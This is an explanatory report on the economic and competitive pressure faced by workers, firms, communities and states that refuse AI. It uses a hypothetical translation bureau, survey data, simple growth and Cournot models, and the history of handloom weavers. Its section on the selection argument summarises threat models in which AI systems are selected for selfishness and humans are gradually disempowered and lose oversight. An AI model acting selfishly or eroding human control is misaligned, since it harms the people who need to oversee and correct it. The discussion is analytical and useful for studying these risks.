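# Economic and competitive pressure on groups and institutions that refuse AI

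## What it means to refuse AI and what there is to lose

Refusing AI means choosing not to use it when one could. Individual workers refuse it, and firms, professions, religious communities and states can too. Their reasons include ethics, religion, privacy, pride in a craft and doubt that the software is any good. People have long refused new technologies. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and Old Order Amish communities still do not own cars. There is also an old economic worry that if a technology makes its users richer or faster, people who go without it may lose income, members and influence to them, and may eventually have to choose between the refusal and their livelihood. The selection argument is the strong version of this worry, that competition removes those who refuse a more effective technology, regardless of what anyone intends.

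In this report, a holdout is a person, firm, profession, community or state that could use AI but chooses not to. An adopter is a comparable person or group that does use it.

How much pressure groups that refuse AI face depends on what AI can do. In late 2026, AI systems can draft, edit and translate text, search and summarise documents, write programs, and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with limited supervision. For instance, the programmer Simon Willison used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to turn a government spreadsheet into a finished chart of AI use by firm size (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

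A hypothetical translation bureau employs twelve translators and takes in €1 million a year. Its owner bans AI from the work because she regards translation as a human craft and objects that AI models were trained on the work of translators who never agreed to it. Her competitors in the same city use a model for the first draft and pay a person to correct it.

### Who refuses, and how far

The bureau refuses AI on its owner's orders. Her translators may not have refused anything themselves, and some may use AI at home. A translator who declines to use AI when her employer allows it is refusing as an individual worker. A profession refuses when its rules or customs bind everyone who practises, as they would if the translators' association expelled members who used AI. A community's rule applies to people because they are members, and a state can bind everyone on its territory by law, though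 it cannot bind its rivals. These differences affect how easily people can leave. A translator can move to a competitor next month, but someone who leaves a religious community may also leave family behind.

The strictest form of refusal is not using AI at all. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a survey of students' use of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), found it in 13% of those who answered the open questions. These students treat the matter as settled, whatever the task, the course policy or the deadline. Other students with low scores for AI use weigh each case and often decide against it. The two groups can score nearly the same on a scale of AI use, and the study reports that its statistical results stop making sense when they are combined. A low count of AI use therefore isn't enough to distinguish people who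 refuse AI out of conviction from those who just use it sparingly.

A milder refusal keeps AI out of only the core work. The bureau could forbid it for translation and still let the office manager use it for advertisements. Official statistics largely miss this kind of refusal. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about any business function. Willison shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Some of that increase must be real growth, but the new wording probably explains most of it, since only five months had passed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of AI-using firms use it in three or fewer business functions, most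 often sales and marketing. A translation bureau that uses AI only for advertisements therefore counts as an adopter in the American figures.

A third possibility is to use no AI oneself but to buy from people who do. The bureau's accountant may work with AI, and so may the company that makes its dictionary software. If that makes their services cheaper, the bureau's costs fall a little, but it faces the same competition for customers. The distinction between using AI and buying from people who use it is also hard to maintain. If the bureau sends its overflow work to freelancers who run it through a model, it is buying AI output that it doesn't allow its own staff to produce.

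Finally, a holdout can own shares in AI firms. If the owner of the translation bureau puts her savings into them, and AI then takes her customers while those firms profit, her shares should gain value as the bureau loses business. This insures her own income, but not that of her translators unless they hold shares too. It also does not bring the bureau recruits or a say in how the trade works.

Some refusers also withhold material from AI developers. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, describes people who decline to use generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and also take their art off searchable platforms. Removing their art makes them harder to find for buyers, who use the same platforms.

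### Refusers, late adopters and people without access

Many people who do not use AI have never refused it. Some are late adopters, who have not got round to it or are waiting for someone to show that it is worthwhile. Others lack the tools, the knowledge or their employer's permission. When going without AI becomes a serious disadvantage, late adopters start using it. Refusers accept the disadvantage, and people without access face it without having chosen to.

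Two surveys tried to separate deliberate refusers from other non-users and got different proportions. *Digital self-Efficacy as a foundation for a generative AI usage framework* (2026), a French-language study of university teachers, counted 35.8% as users and 41.1% as non-users for practical reasons such as lack of time or training. The rest, a little under a quarter of the sample and a bit over a third of the non-users, had decided against AI for reasons including ethics, ideology, distrust of the systems and lack of interest. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) classed 59.5% of non-users as deliberate and the other 40.5% as either unaware of chatbots or unable to use them. The surveys covered different populations, and both counted people who simply see no use for AI as deliberate non-users.

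The Italian survey also shows that people can choose not to use AI without ruling it out for good. Only 31.9% of the deliberate non-users expressed complete disinterest in future use. That is about one in five of all non-users, which is probably a better guide to how many would keep refusing under pressure than the 59.5% who were non-users by choice.

The best figures for American workers come from the polling company Gallup. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* puts non-users, defined as people who use AI once a year or less, at 50% of employed adults in the first quarter of 2026. It also links non-use to layoffs. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that by August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, which leaves 47% who did not. Only 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily.

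Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports why some employees don't use AI, based on Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees. The figures cover only non-users whose organisation makes AI available, so they exclude people who had no opportunity to refuse it. Of these non-users, 46% prefer to keep working as they do now, 43% are ethically opposed to AI, 43% worry about privacy, security or compliance, and 39% do not believe AI can help with their work. Many gave more than one reason.

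Kemp reports that 25% of infrequent users are also ethically opposed to AI but use it anyway, so the 43% should not be read as a count of committed refusers. Among employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use, 78% use it frequently, compared with 44% of other employees. Part of this gap may exist because managers are more supportive where AI is more useful, but the gap still suggests that a good part of non-use is habit that a different manager could change.

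A smaller share of firms than of workers uses AI, at least by the official American count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. That share rose to 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Bureau's results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

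The Bureau reworded its question between those two dates to comply with a presidential order of September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering no fell from 65.8% to 61.9% after the change, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the confusion. More than six in ten American firms still say they do not use AI.

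Few of them seem to be refusing on principle. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives national results from a supplement to the same survey, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. Across the United States, 56.2% of firms did not plan to use AI in the next six months and another 22.2% were unsure. Among firms without such plans, the most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to their business, followed by not knowing what it could do. A roofing company that sees no use for a chatbot is more like a late adopter than like the translation bureau.

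Counting firms also overstates the share of employees whose firms don't use AI, because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% did when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. The Census question covers only the previous two weeks, which may explain part of the gap. In the survey of executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. If most adopters have gained so little, most holdouts cannot yet have lost much business to them.

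### What there is to lose

A holdout can lose income, members and influence. What each of these means depends on the kind of holdout.

| Holdout | Income | Members | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | Wages, fees | Does not apply to one person | Standing with employer and colleagues |
| Firm | Revenue, profit | Staff and recruits | Market share, say over prices and contract terms |
| Profession | Typical earnings of practitioners | Practitioners and trainees | Control over standards of work |
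| Community | Household income | Children who stay, converts | Votes, land, standing with neighbours |
| State | National income | Population, especially skilled emigrants | Military and diplomatic weight |

Each loss can be relative or absolute. A relative loss is a falling share of income, population or influence, even if the holdout's level stays the same or rises. An absolute loss is a fall in that level.

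Suppose the bureau's competitors together take in €9 million, so that the bureau has 10% of the market. Their revenue grows by 8% a year after inflation and the bureau's by 2%. The growth gap, the difference between the yearly growth rates of adopters and holdouts, is six percentage points. After ten years the bureau takes in about €1.22 million, more than ever before, but its share of the market has dropped to 5.9%, which is a relative loss but not an absolute one. If the bureau's revenue instead fell by 5% a year, it would take in about €600,000 after ten years and could no longer pay twelve translators.

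Survey figures on small American businesses show both kinds of loss. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 68% of businesses that used AI frequently reported higher revenue in 2025, against 37% of those that used it rarely or never. Revenue fell at 8.7% of the frequent users and 21% of the rare or never users. The businesses that used little or no AI fell behind as a group, but revenue did not fall at about four in five of them. The figures do not show that AI caused the difference, as PYMNTS warns, since a growing business has more money and more reason to try new tools. They also group firms that rarely use AI with firms that refuse it outright.

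Whether a purely relative loss matters depends on what the holdout wants. The bureau's owner may be content with €1.22 million and a craft she believes in. Influence is harder to keep because it is relative. A bureau with 6% of the market has less say over the city's standard contract than one with 10%, even if its finances are sound. A relative loss of income can also lead to an absolute loss of members. If competitors start paying their staff much more, some of the twelve translators will leave, even though the bureau has never cut wages.

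### Persisting, shrinking, giving in

Over time, a holdout can persist, shrink or give in. It persists if it keeps refusing and its income and membership stay roughly steady, even if its share of the total falls. It shrinks if it keeps refusing but its income or membership falls, and the decline may level off or continue until nothing is left. It gives in if it ends the refusal, openly or in practice, because it is losing too much by refusing.

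The outcome for a group can differ from the outcome for its members. If four of the translators leave for competitors because the pay is better, and use AI there, they have given in as workers, while the bureau has only shrunk. A bureau that lasts for decades may end up with an entirely different staff.

When an owner gives in openly, the change is easy to see because the ban is lifted. It may also happen quietly, as when a translator with a deadline pastes a difficult page into a chatbot and the owner does not ask. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, which hints at how often AI use goes beyond official policy. Part of the difference arises because the question about workers covers six months and the question about firms covers two weeks. Many of the firms involved also probably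 have no rule against AI.

Motive also matters to the definition. If the owner lifts the ban because she now thinks a corrected machine draft can be good work, she has changed her mind, possibly without any pressure. An outsider would have trouble telling this apart from giving in to pressure, and so might she if the bureau had been losing customers for three years by then.

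## The selection argument: why holdouts might be displaced

The selection argument concerns the whole translation trade after decades of competition. If bureaus that use AI grow faster, survive more often and attract more imitators, most of the trade will eventually use AI, whatever any single owner decides. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether or why the bureau owner lifts her ban.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates the argument with a modern clothing company that insists on manual looms. Competitors with industrial looms would easily beat it, and Hendrycks expects the same to happen to businesses that keep people on tasks at which AI has become faster and more reliable. The example makes the case look simpler than it is, because an industrial loom plainly makes ordinary cloth more cheaply than a manual one, while it is much less clear whether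 AI gives a translation bureau a comparable advantage.

Most of Hendrycks's paper is about competition among AI systems, which he expects to favour systems that act selfishly. He also argues that competition pushes firms and governments to hand more work and more decisions to AI, with less and less checking, and that holdouts lose influence to those that go along.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence bit by bit, without any AI system trying to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every social role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Anyone who resisted the pressure to replace people would eventually lose out to those who gave in.

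A theory called military–economic adaptationism leaves more room for choice. It belongs to an old debate about technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society. According to the theory, economic and military competition keeps societies on that path because those that leave it fall behind. This competition constrains large groups over long periods much more than small groups over short ones. For example, one city's translators could work without AI for a generation, but the world's translation industry could not.

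Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* offers some support for the military half of the theory. It argues that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the spread of technology, since a country that lags behind is easier to attack or coerce.

### What has to be true

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so firms can meet them too, since a successful firm opens branches and its competitors copy its methods.

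The claim that holdouts will disappear requires somewhat more. It rests on four premises:

- Some groups use AI and others do not, and the difference lasts for years.
- AI gives adopters a real advantage, such as lower costs or faster growth.
- Both groups depend on something shared and limited, such as customers, staff or land.
- No binding agreement stops adopters from using their advantage.

Any of these conditions can fail in a particular trade. If nearly every bureau uses AI for some texts and not for others, there is no lasting group of holdouts for competition to act on. If correcting a machine draft takes as long as translating from scratch, adopters have no advantage. If the bureau's clients want only human translation and its competitors' clients want only cheap translation, the two barely compete. If a court accepts only human translations, adopters cannot use their advantage there.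 Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop selection, though he thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

The selection argument depends on an easily overlooked premise that adopters and holdouts compete for the same resources. Without that competition, adopters can still outgrow holdouts, but they don't displace them because they take nothing from them.

### Slower growth, failure and imitation

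The bureau could lose its place by growing more slowly than its competitors, by closing, or by copying them.

If a firm that refuses AI still grows, but more slowly than its competitors, its loss is relative. Its owner could have a full order book every year while her competitors open new offices.

Failure is more abrupt, and it depends on the bureau's reserves as well as the size of the adopters' advantage. Suppose the bureau takes in €1 million and spends €950,000. If competition forces it to cut its prices by 6% and it sells the same amount of work, it loses €10,000. With a rich patron to cover the loss, the same bureau could carry on for decades.

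Imitation can spread AI through a trade faster than processes that require firms to close. It also doesn't require AI to work very well. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can help an AI system to spread. An owner who sees that growing businesses use AI may copy them, even if they grew for other reasons. Competition could then remove holdouts from the trade even if AI never gave adopters a real advantage.

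Holdouts can change their beliefs as well as their business practices. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, criticises the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but also tries to construct its strongest version. In that version, the people who see most clearly what is going wrong tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies because they morally oppose it. This makes them a shrinking minority. Some of them do take part, and they gradually change their beliefs because they want to feel that what they are doing is sensible. A community of holdouts could lose members this way without anybody arguing them out of their convictions.

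### How quickly a share shrinks

Slower growth is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Let s0 be the holdouts' share of total output at the start, and let g be the growth gap. After t years, their share is

s(t) = s0 / (s0 + (1 − s0)e^(gt))

where e is about 2.718. To see why, set total output at the start to 1 and let the holdouts' output grow at a rate h. After t years the holdouts produce s0 × e^(ht) and the adopters produce (1 − s0) × e^((h+g)t). When one divides the holdouts' output by the total, e^(ht) cancels. The holdouts' own growth rate therefore drops out, and only the gap remains.

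Holdouts who start with 10% of output would have these shares later:

| Growth gap | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 9.1% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 points | 8.3% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 5 points | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 points | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.07% |

These figures use continuous compounding, so they differ slightly from figures that add growth once a year. A six-point gap over ten years gives 5.7% here, compared with 5.9% for the bureau in the earlier example.

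The formula alone shows only a relative loss, so the holdouts could be growing more prosperous even in the bottom row. If their output grows by 1% a year, it will be about 65% higher after 50 years, however fast the adopters grow.

The duration of the gap also matters as much as its size, since g and t enter only as a product. A gap of ten points that closes after ten years reduces the holdouts' share by the same amount as a gap of two points that lasts for fifty. If AI instead raises the adopters' output by 30% once, and both groups grow equally fast afterwards, the holdouts' share falls from 10% to 7.9% and stays there. The strong form of the selection argument therefore holds only if AI keeps the adopters growing faster than the holdouts, for instance because each new generation of models widens their lead.

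Failure and imitation change the result because they remove holdouts from the group. Suppose each surviving holdout's output grows by 1% a year, but 2% of holdouts close or start using AI each year and none replace them. The group's combined output then shrinks by about 1% a year and is about 40% lower after 50 years, even though each remaining holdout produces more than it did at the start. If new holdouts of similar size replaced those that left, the group's output would grow by 1% a year again.

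### From a smaller share to an absolute loss

A holdout whose income is rising can still become poorer if the prices of the things she needs rise faster. This could happen if adopters use their growing income to bid for the same land, energy and materials.

The effect is clearest for land because its supply is nearly fixed. Suppose a region has 1,000 hectares and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, so each group gets land in proportion to its income. Holdouts with 10% of the region's income use 100 hectares. After 50 years with a gap of two points, their share of income falls to 3.9% and they use 39 hectares. With a gap of ten points, they use less than one. Meanwhile, their income has risen by 65%, so they can buy 65% more of anything whose price hasn't changed.

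Whether holdouts are worse off overall depends on how much of their budget goes on things in fixed supply, such as land. For a gap of two points, a spending-weighted geometric average of the gain in ordinary goods and the loss of land puts the break-even point at about 35% of the budget, and holdouts who spend more than that on things in fixed supply end up poorer. For a gap of ten points, the break-even point is about 9%. Most households that pay rent spend more than that on housing, though only part of the rent is for the land.

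The example leaves out several things that would help holdouts. A farmer who owns her fields outright doesn't have to outbid anyone for them, and their rising price makes her wealthier. When energy and many materials become more expensive, suppliers can produce more of them, so the high prices may not last. AI could also make other goods cheaper, including for people who never use it. Absolute loss is therefore most plausible for holdouts who rent where land is scarce and adopters want to be.

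Hendrycks uses gorillas to make a similar point about humans and AI. Most people don't want to harm gorillas, but gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals. Adopters could likewise displace holdouts without any hostility, just by offering more for the same building.

In the replies to Davidson's notes, one commenter expects people who aren't rich to end up in Malthusian competition, in which numbers grow until most have barely enough to live on, against AIs that are more productive and can multiply much faster. Davidson answers that keeping everyone alive would be very cheap for such a rich economy, at least with some limits on population growth, and that even someone with decent savings today could probably afford to live indefinitely. The cost may be small relative to the whole economy, but a holdout has to pay for food and housing out of her own income,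 so his answer reassures her only if she has savings or somebody richer is willing to pay.

### Living on capital

Davidson's main economic objection is that people don't need to compete with AI for work if they own things. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest their money for them. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, competition among them might push wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax those wages heavily.

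Davidson's argument challenges the idea that humanity as a whole loses its economic power to machines, but it doesn't show that each person keeps theirs. He himself says that only "a small fraction of" humans would own capital that brings in significant income, and that economic power would become much more concentrated. His account therefore comes closer to describing the problem for a holdout with few assets than to solving it.

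Suppose one of the bureau's translators earns €40,000 a year and has €20,000 in savings. At a return of 5% after inflation, her savings bring in €1,000 a year, and she would need €800,000 to replace her wages. If an AI boom raised returns to 15%, she would need only about €267,000, and her savings would reach that amount in about nineteen years, before tax, if she spent none of them. She could then refuse AI for the rest of her life. But she would have to earn a living in the meantime, so capital is most useful to holdouts who start saving well before their wages fall.

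Living on capital also protects her income better than it protects her share of total income. If she spends the whole return each year, her savings stop growing, while the savings of people who reinvest keep growing.

The translator also faces a practical difficulty in investing. Davidson imagines superhuman AI investing on people's behalf, but someone who refuses AI would not use it. She could instead buy and hold an index fund, which owns a small piece of every company on a list. Kulveit replied to Davidson that it is hard to index an economy that is changing radically, presumably because the companies that will matter most may not be on the list yet. Another commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Someone else answered that the same rules restrict AIs at least as much, and would favour the people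 who are allowed to invest. That answers the worry about AIs owning everything, but it doesn't help the translator, who is probably not one of those people.

If she shares the bureau owner's ethical objection to how developers trained their models, she may also not want to live on their profits.

Davidson also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on what people already own. The state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly interest. This would help a poor holdout more than anything else in his notes, because she would receive the income whether or not she used AI. It would probably have support well beyond holdouts, since adopters who had lost their jobs would want it too.

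The weakness of any such plan is its reliance on the state. Kulveit replies that property rights, taxes and redistribution work only while a government enforces them. His example is HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has little say in how it is spent. Davidson sees no great change here, because people who live on wages already depend on the state to protect what they own. A commenter answered that losing one's savings is much less dangerous for someone who can still earn a wage. This seems right, and it means that a holdout with a job and some savings is safer than one with larger savings but no job.

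### Agreement among the leaders

Davidson also doubts that competition would force everyone to go along, because only a few countries and companies control the most advanced AI. If its developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, these leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. When the same sides meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement, so holding back can become stable.

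The replies give several reasons why agreement could fail anyway. One commenter points out that the parties would have to divide the gains from cooperation, and there is no obviously correct way to do so. In his strongest version of the opposing case, Davidson adds that one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code to know whether its promises were reliable, and neither country would want to reveal these to a rival. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that better diplomats might not help. If several states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might race to commit themselves first, or the states with weaker ones might refuse any complicated deal for fear of being cheated.

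If Davidson is right and the leaders do agree, their agreement would protect their own control over AI, but a holdout in an ordinary trade needs protection from competitors who use AI. The bureau's competitors could keep using the models that already exist. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could still happen to help the bureau, because its competitors' advantage would grow more slowly too. To stop the competition itself, the translators and their employers would need their own agreement, and there are far more translation bureaus than leading AI companies.

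### How strong the pressure is

Davidson's most useful objection for holdouts is that Kulveit and colleagues never establish how strong the selection is. He asks for concrete examples of incentives to do things that harm people, and for analysis of how these compare with the reasons to resist them. He tries to think of examples himself and isn't convinced that the pressures are strong.

Hendrycks is more confident. He regards natural selection as certain once its basic conditions hold, but he too leaves its strength open. He offers no measurements, but expects selection to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if many different ones exist, or if economic or international competition is fierce.

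How selection affects holdouts depends almost entirely on its intensity. If holdouts start with 10% of output and grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than adopters, they still have 9.1% after 50 years. With a gap of ten points, they are almost gone. Only the larger gap would affect many people within a working life. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had not yet seen AI affect productivity, so the gap was probably still small in most industries. The survey is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, when firms will have better models and more practice in using them.

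Weak selection would also help a holdout who owns little, because she needs no shares or seat at the negotiations to benefit from it. But she would benefit less than a richer holdout, because a bureau with savings can survive several years of small losses, while one that barely covers its costs may close in the first bad year.

Davidson thinks that a gradual process leaves people time to see what is happening and respond. That is true of the bureau's owner, who can check her market share every year and lift the ban if it falls too far. But waiting weakens a holdout group that wants to change the rules instead, because its money and votes shrink along with its share. Davidson also describes a minority that keeps its share of the world's wealth and is still outvoted on how to use the rest.

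In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) see the slowness itself as a danger, because no single change looks catastrophic. They recommend that organisations and governments track over the years how many humans belong to their decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They also advise organisations to check whether they could still return to human decision-making, which would require keeping people with the necessary expertise. Holdouts may be useful here. If a translation bureau that had used AI for fifteen years wanted to return to human translation, it would probably have to hire people who could still do the work from a bureau that had never stopped.

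## Firms and producers: competition on price

The selection argument works only if adopters have an advantage over holdouts that sell to the same customers. The simplest advantage for a firm is a lower cost of production. An adopter whose costs fall can profitably produce more. The extra supply pushes the market price down, and the holdout has to sell at the lower price even though its costs haven't changed.

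### How a rival's lower cost reaches the holdout

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model of this kind of competition in 1838. In his model, two firms make the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on their combined output. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each firm can make a unit for 60.

If a firm produces q units at a cost of c each, and its rival produces r units, the firm's profit is (100 − q − r − c) × q. This is highest when q = (100 − c − r)/2, so a firm does best to produce less when its rival produces more. With both costs at 60, each firm sells 13.3 units at a price of 73.3 and earns 178.

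Now one firm adopts AI and its cost falls to 40. If the holdout keeps producing 13.3 units, the adopter earns the most by producing 23.3, and the price drops to 63.3. The holdout then makes only 3.3 on each unit, so it cuts production to 8.3. That leaves room for the adopter to expand to 25.8, and the holdout cuts again. The changes get smaller each time, until the adopter sells 26.7 units and the holdout 6.7, at a price of 66.7. The holdout sells half as much as before at half the margin, so its profit falls by three quarters, to 44.

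| Adopter's cost | Market price | Holdout's sales | Holdout's profit | Adopter's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 178 | 178 |
| 57.6 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 157 | 223 |
| 54 | 71.3 | 11.3 | 128 | 300 |
| 40 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 44 | 711 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

When the adopter's cost falls to 20, the price falls to 60, which is the holdout's cost per unit, so the holdout sells nothing. A real firm would probably close earlier, because it also has overheads such as rent, which these profits leave out. If the holdout's overheads are 100, it can no longer cover them once the adopter cuts its cost by more than a sixth, to below 50.

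A moderate saving that spreads through a whole trade can also harm a holdout as much as a huge saving by one competitor. Suppose three firms share the market and two of them cut their costs to 40. The price again falls to 60 and the holdout sells nothing, although neither adopter's cost is close to 20.

AI could also improve the adopter's product without making it cheaper to produce. If buyers would pay 20 more for each of the adopter's units, the holdout loses the same amount as when the adopter's cost falls by 20.

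### What softens the loss

In this model, a small saving by the adopter does limited damage to the holdout. If the adopter's cost falls by 4%, to 57.6, the holdout loses about 12% of its profit and can still pay overheads of 100.

Product differences help more. Suppose an extra unit from the adopter lowers the holdout's price half as much as an extra unit from the holdout does. With equal costs of 60, each firm sells 16 units and earns 256. When the adopter's cost falls to 40, the holdout still sells 13.3 units and earns 178, which is 31% less than before. With identical products, the loss is 75%. Even if the adopter's cost fell to zero, the holdout would sell 8 units. A translation bureau that mostly translates poetry is in this position if its competitors mostly translate instruction manuals.

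Growing demand can also offset a competitor's cost advantage. If buyers come to value the product more, so that the price is 120 minus total output, the holdout facing an adopter with a cost of 40 sells 13.3 units and earns 178, as it did before AI. Its share of sales still drops from a half to two-sevenths. But this takes a lot of growth, because buyers have to want 75% more units at the old price.

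Some markets are harsher on the holdout than Cournot's. If the two firms set prices instead of quantities, and buyers always choose the cheaper of two identical products, the holdout loses every customer once the adopter charges less than 60. A 4% saving is then enough to shut the holdout down.

### The agricultural treadmill

Holdouts can be under pressure even when adopters aren't getting rich. The American economist Willard Cochrane explained why in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), calling the process a treadmill. A farmer who adopts a better seed or machine early can grow more at a lower cost, and one farm is too small to move the price of grain much, so she profits for a few seasons. Her neighbours see this and adopt the same method, total output rises, and the price falls sharply because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. The early adopters lose their extra profit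 and need the next improvement to get it back.

Farmers who never adopted the new machines have to sell at the new, lower price while their costs stay the same. Many sell their farms, often to neighbours who want more land for their machines. Most of the gain goes to people who buy food.

In the two-firm model, the adopter with a cost of 40 earns 711 while its rival refuses AI. If the rival also adopts AI and cuts its cost to 40, both earn 400, and the first adopter loses more than half of its extra profit. The rival has a strong reason to adopt, because its profit rises from 44 to 400.

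If every other translation bureau in a city used AI and competition made them pass the savings on to clients, their owners might be no better off than before. A bureau that refused AI would still have to match the lower prices, but without the savings. Weak profits among firms that adopt AI are therefore poor evidence that firms that refuse it are safe.

### The handloom weavers

Britain's cotton handloom weavers are the best-known producers to have lost to cheaper competitors. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) traces their earlier rise to mechanized spinning. From the 1780s, spinning mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn, and manufacturers needed many more people to weave it. Around 1770, a weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, he earned roughly 35% more than the labourer on average. By the middle of the nineteenth century,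 he earned only a quarter to a third of the labourer's wage.

| Year | Cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1780 | none | 37,000 | none |
| 1792 | none | 95,000 | none in lasting commercial use |
| 1806 | 0% | 184,000 | hundreds |
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
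| 1850 | 97% | 43,000 | 249,627 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. Averaged over the day, its shuttle crossed the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. The mills could still compete because they ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid women less than handloom weavers earned. They also had a dressing machine that coated the yarn with flour paste before weaving, so one weaver could mind two looms.

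The weavers' high pay made such a slow machine worth using. Allen calculates that if they had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, a power loom with a dressing machine would have needed about 70 crossings a minute to undercut them. Power looms didn't reach that speed until around 1820. He argues that the power loom might never have been invented if weaving had stayed badly paid, because nobody would have funded the extra years of development.

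Cheaper cloth hit the weavers so hard because most of the price went to others. In the good years, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence, and the yarn in it cost 189. The weaver was paid from what remained after the manufacturer had taken his costs and income. On Allen's figures, an 18% fall in the price of cloth, to 245 pence, would have cut a weaver's income by nearly half, back to 70% of a labourer's wage. A translation bureau is less exposed in this respect because it buys few materials, but it still has to pay its rent and office staff out of a falling price.

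Handloom weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, but their number didn't fall much until the 1830s. From 1820 to 1832, the number of power looms rose sevenfold while the number of handloom weavers fell by only 5%. One reason is that demand grew fast. Allen's estimates imply that British cloth output nearly doubled in those twelve years, so the mills could take over more than half of production without much reducing the amount people wove by hand. Power looms also spread from coarse cloth to finer weaves only gradually, as their design improved.

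The weavers also lasted because a handloom in a cottage cost almost nothing to run, so a weaver could keep matching the mill's price by accepting less pay, until he earned little more than he needed to survive. Low pay protected hand weaving for even longer in Ulster, where the linen industry could have used power looms with only minor changes. Employers there could hire a handloom weaver for a shilling a day and saw little reason to buy machines until the famine of the 1840s and emigration made workers scarce and raised wages.

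Few of these weavers were refusing the power loom. According to Allen, the smallest efficient mill had 100 looms and required about £4,500 for the building and machinery, far more than a cottage weaver could afford. Mills didn't have enough jobs for all the weavers either. If one person minded two looms, the 100,000 power looms of 1832 employed about 50,000 weavers, most of them women, while 227,000 people still wove by hand. Some men probably could have worked in a mill but stayed at home because they hated factory hours, and weavers also campaigned for a legal minimum wage. But most hand weavers kept working for less and less money because their skill was useful in only one trade.

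The weavers' history shows how far and for how long falling prices can push down the income of people who compete with a machine. It is weaker evidence of how long people will refuse a machine they could use. A translator who decides to use AI needs a subscription rather than a mill, so she can stop losing income much sooner than a weaver could, as long as clients still pay people to work with the software. If clients begin to use it without her, her position is close to the weaver's.

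### Lancashire's automatic looms

Lancashire's mills later became holdouts themselves. In the 1890s the American firm Draper began selling the Northrop loom, which replaced empty yarn bobbins without stopping, so one weaver could mind many more looms. American mills bought it in large numbers, while most Lancashire mills kept their older power looms. After the First World War, Lancashire lost much of its export trade, especially to Japan and India's own mills, and its cotton industry shrank for decades.

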